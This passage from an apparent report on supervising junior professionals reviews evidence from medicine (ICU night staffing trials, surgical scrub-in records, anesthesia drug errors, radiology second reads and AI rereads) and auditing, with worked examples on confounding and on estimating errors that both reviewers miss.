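A smaller study, *A Controlled Investigation of Optimal Internal Medicine Ward Team Structure*, tested adding supervisors. A public hospital in Los Angeles County split some of its ward teams so that each attending had two or three trainees instead of five. Trainees and attendings both thought the smaller teams were better for teaching and gave them more time for patients. Length of stay, readmissions and deaths didn't differ, but the smaller teams admitted only 184 patients, too few to detect anything but a very large effect.

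### A specialist in the building at night

Closer supervision seems more likely to help in intensive care, because the patients are sicker and correcting an overnight mistake can't always wait until the morning round. By the early 2010s, a third of academic intensive care units in the United States and nearly three-quarters of units in Europe kept an intensivist (a specialist in intensive care) in the hospital overnight, although there was little experimental evidence that this helped.

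Kerlin, Small and colleagues (2013), in *A Randomized Trial of Nighttime Physician Staffing in an Intensive Care Unit*, tested overnight intensivist staffing for a year in a 24-bed unit at the University of Pennsylvania's hospital. In weeks chosen at random, an intensivist stayed in the unit from 7 p.m. to 7 a.m., took responsibility for all the patients, and examined every new arrival. In the other weeks, three residents covered the night on their own and could telephone the intensivists and fellows (doctors training in intensive care) who had worked the day shift.

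Among 1,598 patients, the intensivist's presence on the first night had no significant effect on any outcome. Patients left the unit at nearly the same rate with or without one (rate ratio 0.98, 95% confidence interval 0.88 to 1.09). When an intensivist was there on the first night, 19% of patients died in the unit, compared with 18% when one wasn't. Kerlin and colleagues also found no significant benefit in any of the three groups that seemed most likely to be helped: patients who arrived at night, the most severely ill, and those who came in the summer, when the residents were newest.

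This trial had a better chance than Finn's of detecting a benefit, because its two arrangements differed more. An intensivist in the unit typically assessed four new patients and two existing ones a night, while one at home typically took two phone calls. Even so, the result did not rule out a benefit that doctors would care about. The confidence interval for deaths in the unit ran from 10% fewer to 28% more. About 18 in every 100 patients died there, so a 10% reduction would save nearly two lives per 100 patients.

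The trial also didn't count errors. If an intensivist corrected a drug dose that would have made a patient uncomfortable for an hour, neither the length of stay nor the number of deaths would change.

Kerlin and colleagues offer several explanations for the result. The unit already had intensivists during the day, so it may have had little room to improve. A new doctor every night may have broken the continuity of care and offset some of the benefit. A well-trained resident with a telephone may do as well as an intensivist at the bedside, or the intensivist may save so few patients that only a much larger trial could detect the difference.

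Earlier observational evidence fits the first explanation. An American study of 49 units found lower mortality with intensivists at night, but only in the 22 units where intensivists didn't routinely look after the patients by day. The hospitals hadn't chosen their staffing at random, so other differences between them could explain the pattern, but it also fits the diminishing returns to extra checking in section 2's search model.

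In Kerlin's comparison weeks, the unit still expected residents to discuss every new admission and every critical event with a fellow or an intensivist within an hour, in person or by telephone. Like Finn's trial, this one tested adding more supervision to a system that already had plenty. Neither trial shows what would happen if a hospital removed its existing supervision, and a trial that did so would be hard to justify to patients.

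### What the reviews of supervision found

The reviews are more favorable to supervision than the two trials, but they draw on weaker studies. In 2012, Farnan and colleagues reviewed 24 controlled studies from several specialties and concluded that patients or trainees did better when already-supervised work got closer supervision. Most of the studies were small, many were not randomized, and few measured supervision objectively. The Database of Abstracts of Reviews of Effects, a British service that appraised such reviews, warned in *A systematic review* (2013) that Farnan and colleagues' search might have missed relevant studies and that readers should treat their conclusions with caution.

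van der Leeuw, Lombarts and colleagues (2012), in *A systematic review of the effects of residency training on patient outcomes*, covered 97 studies, most of them observational. In 43 of these, researchers compared residents' patients with those of fully trained doctors. Thirty-one found no significant difference, although in 12 of the 31 the residents took significantly longer to operate. In most of the studies that bore on supervision, patients of supervised residents did about as well as patients of senior doctors. Two found worse results when residents worked unsupervised.

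This is reassuring about the arrangement as a whole, but it reveals little about how supervision contributes. A supervised resident might match a senior doctor because the supervisor catches her errors, or because the supervisor gave her the easier patients. Three of the studies found worse outcomes for the senior doctors' patients, which van der Leeuw and colleagues attributed to selection.

The same review includes 19 studies of what happens when new residents start work in the summer. Fourteen found no change in patients' outcomes. Since new residents presumably make more errors than the people they replace, supervisors may be catching the extra ones. Most of the extra errors may also do too little harm to affect complications or deaths.

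A later meta-analysis pooled studies of supervision in medicine, nursing and paramedicine, nearly all of them from medicine. It found much larger effects than the trials did. Patients of supervised doctors had a 24% lower risk of death, but the reviewers rated this evidence as low quality, and the studies' results varied by more than chance would explain. Results were more consistent for hands-on work. The risk of death was 32% lower when a supervisor was present at an operation. For other invasive procedures, such as putting a tube into a vein or the chest, direct supervision reduced the risk of complications by two-thirds.

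Part of the gap between these figures and the trials probably comes from bias, since unsupervised procedures may happen more often at night, in emergencies or in badly staffed hospitals, where patients would do worse anyway. But supervision may also help more with procedures than on ward rounds. A supervisor who sees a needle going in at the wrong angle can stop it before it does any harm. On a ward round, the supervisor hears about decisions the resident may have made hours earlier, and the error may lie in something the resident never mentioned.

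### Operations with and without the attending's hands

Surgical records show more clearly who supervised what. In US veterans' hospitals, operating-room nurses note whether a resident was the main surgeon and whether the attending scrubbed in (washed and gowned so they could operate). An attending who hasn't scrubbed in can watch and advise but can't immediately take over.

In *Patient Surgical Outcomes When Surgery Residents Are the Primary Surgeon*, Kashner, Greenberg and colleagues examined 862,425 non-emergency operations from 2004 to 2019 in which a resident was the main surgeon. The attending scrubbed in for 85% of them. Within 30 days, 1.5% of patients died after operations with the attending scrubbed in, and 1.2% after operations without the attending scrubbed in. The complication rates were 9.1% and 6.4%, respectively.

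The attendings scrubbed in for harder operations, which averaged 19.0 on a measure of complexity, against 13.6 for the others. Their patients were also slightly sicker, and the residents they helped were slightly less experienced. The figures therefore don't show that attendings make surgery more dangerous.

Comparing raw death rates with and without a scrubbed attending can be misleading, as an invented example shows. A hospital does 1,000 hard operations and 1,000 easy ones. In easy operations, 1% of patients die whether or not the attending scrubs in. In hard ones, 6% die if the resident operates without a scrubbed attending, and 4% die if the attending scrubs in. Attendings scrub in for most of the hard operations but not for most of the easy ones.

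| | Attending scrubbed | Attending not scrubbed |
|---|---|---|
| Hard operations | 900, with 36 deaths | 100, with 6 deaths |
| Easy operations | 300, with 3 deaths | 700, with 7 deaths |
| All operations | 1,200, with 39 deaths | 800, with 13 deaths |
| Death rate | 3.25% | 1.6% |

In this hospital, having the attending scrub in never harms anyone and prevents a third of the deaths in hard operations. Yet the death rate is twice as high in operations where the attending scrubs in as in those where the attending does not.

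The usual remedy is to compare similar cases. Oliver, Kunac and colleagues (2022), in *Association between operative autonomy of surgical residents and patient outcomes*, used the veterans' records to match 137,749 operations that residents had done without a scrubbed attending with operations in which the attending had scrubbed. They matched on the procedure and on the patient's age, health and other characteristics. Deaths and complications were no different between the two groups. The researchers concluded that giving residents more autonomy was safe and needed.

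The comparison doesn't fully support the first half of that conclusion. In the invented hospital, the 800 patients whose attending didn't scrub in were mostly having easy operations. If attendings had scrubbed in for all of them, 11 would have died instead of 13, a difference that a matched comparison could easily miss. But if attendings had not scrubbed in for the other 1,200 operations, 57 patients would have died instead of 39. Oliver and colleagues tested the equivalent of the first change, but a hospital that wants to give residents more autonomy is considering the second.

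Kashner and colleagues make this point about the matched studies, and they tried to estimate what would have happened if the attendings who scrubbed in had stayed out. There were too few operations without a scrubbed attending to match each of the others, so they used a statistical model to adjust for differences in the patients, procedures, residents and hospitals. They estimated that 2.0 more patients per 1,000 would have died, in addition to the 14.5 per 1,000 who did, and that complications and readmissions would also have risen. Over 15 years of surgery in the veterans' system, this would have meant about 13,700 more deaths.

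The two findings can both be true. Attendings may be good at telling which operations a resident can manage without them, so they scrub in where it helps a lot and stay out where it would add little. In that case, much of the value of supervision comes from the supervisor's judgement about where it is needed.

Kashner's estimate is very uncertain, though. The 95% interval for additional deaths runs from 0.04 to 4.26 per 1,000, and for the total over 15 years from 270 to 28,800. The adjustment can deal only with differences that the records capture, directly or indirectly. Kashner and colleagues ran statistical tests for hidden bias and found none, but they acknowledge that such tests can't prove its absence. (They also work for the Department of Veterans Affairs, whose supervision policy their results support.)

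One result suggests that some bias remained. In urology, the adjusted death rate was about a quarter higher when the attending scrubbed in, probably because attendings scrubbed in when something worried them that the records don't show. The study also counted an attending as scrubbed if he joined at any point during the operation, so if a resident got into trouble and called him in, her case would have been counted as closely supervised. Both biases make supervision look worse than it is.

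Differences between patients also complicate other surgical studies. *Examining the Applicability of Surgical Coaching Rules for Resident Autonomy* compared 2,000 operations at a remote hospital and found more complications and deaths when an attending operated alongside the resident, but the attendings' patients had more illnesses to begin with. The paper suggests that residents' involvement may improve outcomes, but the difference in the patients is a simpler explanation.

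Matching on a risk score may not make the groups comparable either. *Comparing Early and Long-Term Outcomes of “Truly Autonomous” Senior Resident-Led with Consultant-Led* reports on 803 pairs of heart operations, with one operation in each pair done by a senior resident without direct supervision and the other by a consultant. The two groups had comparable risk scores, but the consultants' group included more operations on the aorta and more that combined several procedures.

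In the veterans' data, "less supervised" means only that the attending wasn't scrubbed. The attending was still in the room for 91% of these operations and elsewhere in the operating suite for the rest. So even a perfect comparison would show only the effect of having the supervisor scrubbed and ready to operate, rather than watching or nearby.

### Drug errors during anesthesia

Deaths and complications measure errors only indirectly. *Primary anesthesia provider characteristics and risk factors for intraoperative medication errors* (Ikeda, Koike and colleagues, 2025) counted errors directly in 100,093 operations at a Tokyo university hospital between 2011 and 2023. It found 102 medication errors, such as a wrong drug, a wrong dose or a missed drug.

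| Who gave the anesthesia | Operations | Operations with a drug error | Per 10,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attending alone | 15,415 | 6 | 3.9 |
| Resident with a supervising attending | 46,315 | 52 | 11.2 |
| Intern with a supervising attending | 38,363 | 44 | 11.5 |

Ikeda and colleagues found that the odds of an error were 2.7 times as high with a supervised resident as with an attending alone, and 3.3 times as high with a supervised intern, after adjusting for the patient's age and health, the surgical department and the urgency of the operation. The confidence intervals are wide because the attendings working alone had only six errors.

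So supervision doesn't seem to have brought trainees' work up to the standard of the supervisors' own. Some drug errors happen too quickly for anyone to stop them, and a supervisor who sees the wrong syringe a moment too late can only treat the consequences. An attending at this hospital could also supervise up to three trainees at once.

The study doesn't show whether closer supervision would have helped. Every trainee had a supervisor, and there was no record of how closely each supervisor was watching or how many other patients they had. Studies that measured both could separate the effect of a trainee's inexperience from the effect of a supervisor's divided attention.

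The counts also depend heavily on honest reporting. Most of the errors came to light because the person giving the anesthesia reported them, and some because an operating-room nurse did. The overall rate of 0.10% is far below the 0.37% to 0.73% in other studies that Ikeda and colleagues cite, so many errors probably went unreported. An attending working alone may be the only person who knows that he drew up the wrong dose, while a trainee has a supervisor nearby who may notice and insist on a report. Part of the threefold difference may therefore arise because trainees' errors are reported more often.

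Supervisors also made errors. The attending gave the wrong drug or dose in 17 of the 102 cases, 11 while supervising an operation and six while working alone. Ikeda and colleagues traced ten of the 102 errors to failures of communication, often during handovers, and a second person in the room creates more opportunities for such failures.

Residents' error rates also fall with experience, which complicates comparisons between levels of supervision. *Medication Errors as a Marker of Resident Competency* (Subillaga, Lynch and colleagues, 2024) analyzed more than a million drug orders by surgical residents at one American hospital. The rate of serious errors fell from 1.26 per 1,000 orders in the first year of training to 0.79 in the fifth. Since senior residents usually get looser supervision, a hospital that simply compared closely and loosely supervised residents would find fewer errors among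 the loosely supervised.

These rates include only the errors that the hospital's pharmacy caught, so they have the same weakness as the discrepancy rate. If pharmacists checked first-year residents' orders more carefully, part of the apparent improvement would be due to that difference in checking.

### Complaints, lawsuits and hidden mistakes

Residents often link errors to poor supervision. In *Residents' Ratings of Their Clinical Supervision and Their Self-Reported Medical Errors*, Baldwin, Daugherty and colleagues analyzed a 2009 survey of 634 residents in four specialties. A third said that in the past year they had never cared for patients without adequate supervision, and another 47% said it had happened less than once a month. Of those who had never lacked adequate supervision, 2% reported making an error because of inadequate supervision, compared with 39% of those who had lacked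 it more than once a month.

That contrast is weaker evidence than it seems, because the survey asked about errors *due to* inadequate supervision. Trainees who said they always had enough supervision could hardly blame an error on a lack of it, and the 2% who did were in effect contradicting themselves.

Residents who often lacked supervision were also more likely to report errors from other causes. They were five times as likely to report an error due to inadequate training and three times as likely to report one due to too much work. Poor supervision might lead to errors of every kind. But these residents also reported more depression, anxiety and humiliation at work, so they may have been in worse jobs, or they may have judged everything about their jobs more harshly, including their own mistakes. A one-time survey can't distinguish between these explanations.

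In 2007, Singh and colleagues published an analysis of 889 malpractice cases in which an error had injured a patient. According to a summary in The Hospitalist, a magazine for hospital physicians, trainees played at least a moderately important part in 240 of the cases, and attendings were involved in 106 failures of supervision. Other common problems were errors of judgement, a lack of technical competence and breakdowns in teamwork.

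Such files can show how supervision fails, often in far more detail than a trial can, but they are much less useful for estimating how much harm the failures cause. To learn whether poor supervision raises the risk of injury, one would also need to know how often supervision was just as poor in cases that ended well, and those cases have no files. If attendings were equally hard to reach on nights when nothing went wrong, the 106 failures would be weak evidence that poor supervision caused the injuries. Reviewers who know that a patient was injured may also be quicker to find fault with the supervision. The files also leave out errors that did no serious harm and errors the patient never heard about.

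Some errors also never reach the supervisor because the trainee hides them. LSU Law Center's *Maintaining Supervision*, a guide to the legal duties of teaching physicians, warns that residents tend to hide their mistakes from both attendings and patients. It cites a 1991 study by Wu and colleagues, *Do house officers learn from their mistakes?* ("House officer" is an older term for a resident.) The guide advises making clear to trainees that everyone expects them to make mistakes and that only covering one up is unacceptable.

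Residents may also hide that they need help. Baldwin and colleagues suggest that some do so because the culture of medical training expects them to become steadily more independent. A program director may then have trouble telling which residents need closer supervision. Hiding the need for help also weakens the judgement that seemed to work well in the veterans' hospitals, where attendings decided when a resident could safely operate without them. An attending on a medical ward depends much more on what the resident chooses to tell him than a surgeon does, because a surgeon can watch the resident's hands.

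Concealment also limits what extra supervision can achieve. If a resident is hiding a mistake, the attending may learn nothing new by discussing the case for another ten minutes. The attending is more likely to find the mistake by personally checking the laboratory results or examining the patient.

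## Second readings of trainees' work and the errors both readers miss

The trials in section 3 couldn't show what share of residents' errors their supervisors caught. Radiology departments have better records for this, because the trainee and the supervisor each write an opinion of the same scan. In many teaching hospitals, a resident reads the emergency scans at night and issues a provisional report, which the doctors on duty act on. An attending radiologist rereads the scans, usually the next morning, and issues the final report. Departments have long compared the two reports to check that residents can safely cover the night, and these comparisons are probably the largest record of supervised work in any profession.

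### Night reports and morning rereads

Dean, Qadi and colleagues (2026), in *Accuracy of Provisional Reports by Radiology Residents on Call*, followed this arrangement for three weeks at a large hospital in Nottingham, England. Eleven residents reported 993 CT and MRI scans over 21 nights, and 48 consultants reviewed them. The consultants corrected 14.5% of the reports. Most corrections would not have affected the patient's immediate care, but 5.6% of the reports contained an error that could have, including 1.8% with a major one. The resident hadn't mentioned the finding in 45 of these 56 reports, and had mentioned but misjudged it in the other 11.

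American series are much larger. *Radiology resident preliminary reporting in an independent call environment* (Weinberg, Richter and colleagues, 2015) covered just over four years, in which 93 residents reported on 416,413 examinations. Attendings scored 135,902 of these reports and recorded a major discrepancy in 1.7%. The rate fell slightly with experience, from 1.8% in the residents' third year after medical school to 1.5% in their fifth. Attendings left the other two-thirds of the reports unscored. If they were more likely to score a report when they had found a mistake, the rate for all the reports would be lower.

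*Overnight radiology resident discrepancies* (Dinh, Yazdani and colleagues, 2022) found major discrepancies in 1.0% of reports at a large children's hospital system. Jennifer Tomich and colleagues (2013) found significant discrepancies in 0.3% of 193,722 imaging studies at a hospital in Virginia, according to *Experience matters*, an article on the radiology news site AuntMinnie. The table gives the rates by type of scan.

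| | MRI | CT | X-ray | Ultrasound |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weinberg and colleagues | 3.7% | 2.4% | 1.4% | 0.6% |
| Dinh and colleagues | 11.2% | 1.8% | 0.9% | 0.6% |
| Tomich and colleagues | – | 0.5% | 0.25% | 0.1% |

Among these four types of scan, CT and MRI have the highest rates, probably because they produce far more images than an X-ray and show more of the body. (At the Virginia hospital, attendings read the urgent MRI scans themselves.)

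Discrepancy rates vary far more between hospitals than residents' skill probably does. *Understanding Radiology Discrepancies* reports major discrepancies in 6% of 1,250 CT scans, about twelve times the rate in Virginia. Much of that gap must come from differences in what hospitals count as major and how consistently their attendings record discrepancies. *On-Call Radiology Resident Preliminary Report Major Discrepancies* (Szymanski, Hoang and colleagues, 2025) is a meta-analysis of series like these. Pooling can give a more precise average, but that average still omits the errors that attendings missed.

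Residents most often miss ordinary findings. In the Virginia series, fractures made up 29% of their misses, followed by masses and bleeding on CT and by nodules and signs of infection on chest X-rays. *The Clinical Impact of Resident-attending Discrepancies in On-call Radiology Reporting* lists a similar set among 1,482 discrepancies, led by fractures and pneumonia. The morning reread clearly does some good, since 45% of these discrepancies changed the patient's care, most often by leading to another scan, and 50 led to surgery or another procedure.

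### Who rereads the scan

A resident's discrepancy rate depends heavily on which attending checks the work. *Factors Affecting Attending Agreement with Resident Early Readings* (Sistrom and Deitte, 2008) examined 21,796 night readings of head, neck and spine scans, which nine attendings had reread. One attending recorded a significant disagreement in 5.1% of cases and another in 0.1%. The strictest attending reread 8% of the scans and recorded 47% of all the significant disagreements.

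Sistrom and Deitte then used a statistical model to compare several influences on disagreement. Of the variation the model explained, 61% came from which attending reread the scan and only 15% from which resident read it first. The model explained only a small part of the total variation, perhaps because so much depends on the individual scan. Sistrom and Deitte advise caution in using disagreement rates to judge residents.

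Attendings may have differed because some were fussier about what they wrote down, or because some saw more. *What Factors Affect the Discrepancy Rate*, an editorial on the study, favors the first explanation. Attendings train for years to read scans but not to grade disagreements. If a resident fails to mention mild shrinkage of the brain in a 40-year-old, one attending might mark a significant disagreement and another a minor one. The editorial rejects the second explanation because most academic neuroradiologists wouldn't find it believable, which isn't evidence. If all nine attendings had recorded significant disagreements at the strictest one's rate, there would have been about 1,100 instead of 187. We can't tell from the study how many of the additional 900 or so would have been trivial and how many would have been errors that nobody caught.

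Wildenberg, Chen and colleagues (2017), in *Attending Radiologist Variability and Its Effect on Radiology Resident Discrepancy Rates*, also found that attendings varied widely in how readily they recorded a discrepancy. They simulated the results that an exactly average resident would get. Their department treated a rate above 1.5% on X-rays as a sign that a resident might need help, but the average resident's expected rate on X-rays of bones and joints was 1.53%. Nearly half of average residents would therefore have exceeded the threshold. On chest CT, a resident had read only about 100 scans, so a couple of unlucky scans or a month with a strict attending could push an average resident over the 4% threshold. Wildenberg and colleagues calculated that this threshold would have to rise to nearly 6% for 95% of average residents to stay below it.

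A low discrepancy rate is just as hard to interpret. Diagnostic Imaging, a trade publication, describes a department where an attending was in the building all night. The discrepancy rate for CT was 0.5%, compared with 2.4% in earlier work, and the researchers concluded that the arrangement improved care. It may have done so, because residents who can ask questions before writing their reports will make fewer mistakes. But an attending who gave an opinion overnight may also be slow to overturn it in the morning, which would lower the rate without improving care.

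### Adding a third source

Tomich acknowledges in *Experience matters* that her study didn't cover errors that both the resident and the attending missed. The same is true of every series that relies on the attending's reading alone. Finding those errors requires a third source, such as another reader, an AI system, surgical findings, or the patient's later health.

Dean and colleagues checked patients' notes two years later and found no documented harm, but they looked only at patients whose reports the consultants had corrected. Anyone harmed by an error that both readers missed would be among the other 849 patients.

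*The accuracy of interpretation of emergency abdominal CT*, a British audit, came closer to measuring what second readers miss. For the audit, 109 radiology departments sent in the records of 4,931 patients from 2013 onward. At each hospital, a consultant serving as auditor was to read the scans without seeing the earlier reports, then compare his or her conclusions with them. The first reporters were trainees, the hospitals' own consultants and radiologists working remotely for outside companies, so the results aren't only about trainees.

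For 1,256 patients, a consultant at the hospital had already added a second report to the first. The auditor agreed with both reports in 982 of these cases, with only the second in 147, and with only the first in 39. In the remaining 88, the auditor agreed with neither.

The auditor disagreed with 235 of the first reports, and the second reports had corrected 147 of these, or 63%. This is a rough detection rate, and it includes many minor points. It may well be too high, because some consultants who reread a scan and saw nothing to change probably wrote no second report, and their misses would not appear among the 1,256. The auditor could also be wrong. The second reports fixed 64 major discrepancies and introduced five.

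The first reader, the second reader and the auditor all agreed on 510 of the patients who had both a second report and an operation, but the surgeon found something different in 39 of them, about one in 13. Some of these were probably not reading errors, because a scan may not show a disease in its early stages. The first reports detected 89.5% of cases of ischemic bowel (bowel that has lost its blood supply) when judged against the auditor's diagnosis, but only 72.5% when judged against the surgeon's findings. A second radiologist, however careful, shares some of the first one's limits because both look at the same scans.

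The audit also shows that departments didn't always review the reports most likely to contain errors. Remote radiologists had the highest rate of major discrepancies, at 12.7% among patients who had surgery, yet 22 of the 38 departments that used them didn't routinely review their night reports. Most departments did review trainees' reports, which had a lower rate. They seem to have allocated review by rank, since the remote radiologists were officially of consultant standard. Second reports corrected major discrepancies for 45 surgical patients, but 14 of them had their operation before the second report was available. Only one of the 14 came to harm.

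Results are very different when readers choose which cases to show a colleague. *Radiologist-initiated double reading of abdominal CT* (2016) examined 1,071 scans for which Norwegian consultants had requested a second reading. The British audit, apparently citing the same study, gives a 14% rate of clinically important changes after double reading. These were senior doctors' reports, but the consultants had presumably picked scans they found difficult. This kind of review depends on readers knowing when they are unsure, so it is unlikely to catch a confident mistake.

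### Bleeds that two readers missed

AI systems can reread thousands of scans cheaply, which makes it easier to find errors in reports that two people have already passed. *Retrospective comparison of three commercial artificial intelligence algorithms* (Järlevi, Lindbom and colleagues, 2026) examined head scans from a Stockholm emergency hospital, where the first reader was typically a resident and a fully qualified radiologist read each scan again within a few days. The researchers later ran three AI products on 3,902 of these scans and had a radiologist examine every scan that any reader or product had flagged.

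The first readers missed 24 of the 176 confirmed bleeds. The second readers found 16 of those 24, and at least one AI product flagged each of the other eight. Most of the bleeds that people overlooked were very small, shallow and near the top of the brain.

The second readers found only 67% of the bleeds that the first readers had missed. They found 95.5% of all the bleeds, but the first readers had already reported most of those. The 67% is more relevant for judging review, because a reviewer adds nothing by finding what is already in the report. Missing a third of these bleeds falls between moderate and high dependence in the formulas from section 2. The true detection rate may be lower than 67%, since nobody re-examined the 3,517 scans that both readers and all three products had passed as clear.

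Other AI rereads have found fewer errors. *Retrospective analysis and prospective validation of an AI-based software* covered 2,916 head scans from an Australian hospital and found at most four bleeds that the reports should have mentioned but didn't. The two it describes in detail were small.

Topff, Steltenpool and colleagues (2024), in *Artificial intelligence-assisted double reading of chest radiographs*, used AI software to compare 25,104 chest X-rays with the reports that radiologists had already signed. The software flagged 5,289 possible omissions. A radiologist working for the software company looked through these and kept 47, and the hospitals' own radiologists confirmed 35, or 0.1% of all the X-rays.

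That 0.1% is a minimum, and the true rate may be much higher. The company's radiologist spent an average of three seconds on each flagged X-ray and had no earlier images for comparison. Working quickly made sense because most of the flags were obviously wrong, but a reviewer who rejects 99% of flags at that speed could easily reject a few real errors. Two earlier studies that Topff and colleagues cite looked only at X-rays that radiologists had reported as normal, and found important misses in 2.4% and 11.3% of them.

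The errors that remain after an attending signs the report may also differ from those that attendings catch. In Tomich's series, the residents' misses on chest X-rays included about as many nodules as signs of infection. Of the 35 confirmed misses in Topff's study, 25 were nodules and four were consolidations (the dense patches that pneumonia often causes). The hospitals and readers were different, so this is only a hint, but a faint nodule would plausibly get past two readers more often than a patch of pneumonia. If so, a department that trained its residents only on attendings' corrections would underemphasize the findings that attendings overlook.

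### Estimating what nobody found

When two people check a text independently, the overlap between the errors they find can be used to estimate how many they both missed. *Outer space independence day*, in Plus Magazine, gives an example in which one proofreader finds 32 misprints and another finds 23, 16 of which the first also found. The second proofreader found half of the first one's 32, so if they worked independently, he probably found about half of all the misprints, which puts the total at about 46. Together they found 39 different misprints, which leaves about seven that both missed.

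In general, let *a* be the number that the first reader finds, *b* the number that the second finds and *c* the number that both find. The estimated total is *ab*/*c*, and as Weisstein, in *Proofreading Mistakes*, shows, the number that both missed is roughly

(*a* − *c*)(*b* − *c*)/*c*

The same calculation works for scans. *Deep learning algorithm in detecting intracranial hemorrhages on emergency computed tomographies* (Kundisch et al., 2021) compared radiologists' reports with an AI system's reading of 4,946 head scans. There were 205 bleeds identified in both, another 33 only in the reports, and another 29 only in the AI system's reading. The estimated number of bleeds that both missed is 33 × 29/205, or about five.

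The formula fails when the second reader has seen the first report. The first two columns of the table show an invented example in which 100 abnormalities are present and the first reader finds 80. In the first column, the second reader works independently and finds 90% of all the abnormalities. In the second column, he reads the report first, accepts all 80 of its findings, and finds only 12 of the other 20 because the report has reassured him. The last column gives the Stockholm figures.

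| | Second reader independent | Second reader has seen the report | Stockholm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both found | 72 | 80 | 152 |
| Only the first reader found | 8 | 0 | 0 |
| Only the second reader found | 18 | 12 | 16 |
| Estimate of what both missed | 2 | 0 | 0 |
| What both really missed | 2 | 8 | at least 8 |

When the second reader finds everything the first reader found, *a* − *c* is zero, so the estimate is zero no matter how many errors remain. The Stockholm second readers confirmed every bleed that the first readers had found. That could happen by chance if they were very good, but it is what one would expect if they could see the first reports.

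Attendings who review residents' night work can generally see the residents' interpretations. Yee's *Residents' on-call CT reads comparable to faculty's final reports* describes a study of 502 scans with a significant discrepancy rate of 0.8% between the residents' and attendings' readings. Its presenter, Matthew Chan, acknowledged as a limitation that the attendings had the benefit of the residents' interpretations. Radiologists call the tendency to follow an earlier reading "satisfaction of report", according to *Errors, discrepancies and underlying bias in radiology with case examples*.

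*Biasing Influence of ‘Mental Shortcuts’ on Diagnostic Decision-Making* describes an experiment in which 12 radiologists saw a random number that they were told was a colleague's estimate of the chance that the next mammogram contained cancer. Their own first estimates, which they gave before seeing the mammogram, followed the number closely, with a correlation of 0.68. They had little else to go on at that point, so the correlation shows that they trusted the supposed colleague, but not that they then misread the image.

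Even if the second reader doesn't see the first report, the problem isn't fully solved, because some errors are hard for everyone to catch. Suppose 100 bleeds are so obvious that both readers find them all, and another 20 are so faint that each reader finds half, independently of the other. On average, the two readers find 105 bleeds in common, each finds five that the other misses, and both miss five. The formula would give an estimate of only 0.2 for the bleeds both missed. For the same reason, the estimate of five from Kundisch's figures may be too low, even though the AI system worked from the images alone.

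Researchers who count cases of disease from overlapping registers have the same difficulty. *Performance of French medico-administrative databases in epidemiology of infectious diseases* explains that the total comes out too low when a case in one register is more likely to appear in the other, and recommends using at least three sources. For a radiology department, the practical lesson is that an estimate from two readings is at best a lower limit, and from a normal morning review it is close to worthless. (Section 9 covers independent double reading as a way to catch more errors.)

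### What the resident's account leaves out

An attending radiologist who rereads a scan has an advantage over most supervisors, because he can see everything the resident saw. In Nottingham, 45 of the 56 more serious errors were findings that the resident hadn't mentioned, which the consultants could catch because they had the images. They would have had little chance of catching them from the reports alone, since a report that omits a bleed reads the same as a report on a patient who doesn't have one.

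Attendings on wards and in clinics often have only the resident's account of a case. *Supervision in the outpatient clinic* (Gennis and Gennis, 1993) measured what they miss as a result. At a teaching clinic in Milwaukee, attendings listened to the resident present a case and recorded their view of the diagnosis, the treatment, how ill the patient was and how well the resident had done. Then they saw the patient themselves and recorded their view again.

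After seeing the patients, the attendings judged them more seriously ill and rated the residents' performance lower. They often changed the diagnosis or the treatment. They considered the visit valuable for managing the patient in 27% of cases and for teaching in 18%. The visits doubled the time they spent on supervision.

These are the attendings' own judgements, and nobody checked whether their second opinion was better than their first. A doctor who has just examined a patient may also be inclined to think the examination was worthwhile. The study is more than 30 years old and comes from one clinic. Still, the attendings' two opinions concerned the same patient on the same visit, so differences between patients can't explain the change, as they might in the surgical records in section 3.

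These errors are of a different type from a missed nodule. As with the swollen ankles in section 1, the attending can't find the problem by thinking longer about the resident's account. A second attending who heard the same account would do no better, even if he formed his opinion independently, so someone has to go back to the patient. In the British audit, surgeons operated on 23 patients whose scans had first been reported as normal, and found a disease such as appendicitis or a blocked bowel in at least nine. The surgeons presumably had reasons from the bedside for not accepting the reports.

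The lower ratings also matter because an account that leaves out a problem makes the patient seem healthier and the resident more competent. In the search model in section 2, a reviewer who underestimates the error rate checks too little, so an incomplete account could both hide the error and give the supervisor a reason not to look for it.

Seeing every patient would avoid this but take twice as long. To see only the 27% for whom the visit would matter, a supervisor would have to identify them from the residents' accounts, which don't contain the missing information.

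## Experiments with planted errors in the work of junior professionals

In the hospital records described in section 4, nobody could count the errors that both readers had missed. Experimenters can avoid this problem by planting the errors themselves, so they know how many there are to find.

Suppose a researcher plants 20 errors in the file for a fictional audit. A reviewer reports 11 problems, nine of which are planted errors, so her detection rate is 45%. The other two may be false alarms, or they may be mistakes the researcher made by accident while preparing the file.

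An example from auditing shows why planting errors is worthwhile. Auditors often write to a company's customers to ask whether they owe what the company's books show. *Research on the Nature, Characteristics, and Causes of Accounting Errors* (Caster, Massey and Wright, 2000) lists five studies in which researchers planted equal numbers of overstated and understated debts. In all five, the letters exposed more of the overstatements, perhaps because customers are quicker to complain about a bill that is too high. An audit firm that looked only at the errors it had found would wrongly conclude that most errors in its clients' books were overstatements.

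The design has its own weaknesses. Reviewers usually know they are in a study and may read more carefully than they normally would. Experimenters also plant far more errors than most real files contain, because at a realistic rate they would need thousands of pages to get a useful count. As section 2 described, people tend to find a larger share of errors when errors are common. The extra care and the higher error rate probably both make the measured detection rate too high. On the other hand, reviewers in an experiment don't know the client, can't question the junior and have less at stake, which may lower the rate.

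Planted errors may also differ from real ones. An experimenter has to be sure that a planted error is wrong, which rules out many of the doubtful judgements that experienced people argue about. Most experiments use few different errors. If 100 reviewers look for the same ten, the result is strong evidence about the reviewers but much weaker evidence about errors in general.

### What each rank finds in an audit file

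Auditing has the closest studies of senior people reviewing juniors. Staff auditors, the most junior rank, test a client's accounts and record the tests and their conclusions in workpapers. A senior auditor reviews the workpapers, and then a manager does. Bamber and Ramsay (2001), in *Research Summary 13*, put the time spent on review at more than half of an audit manager's working hours.

Researchers sort the errors in workpapers into two types. Gold, Gronewold and Salterio (2010), in *The Impact of Error-Management Climate, Error Type and Error Originator*, define a mechanical error as a wrong calculation or a number copied wrongly from elsewhere in the file. A conceptual error is a misused procedure or a misread result, so that the auditor doesn't do the further work the evidence calls for. A junior who adds up a column of unpaid bills incorrectly makes a mechanical error, while one who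 adds it up correctly but doesn't see that a third of the customers dispute their bills makes a conceptual error.

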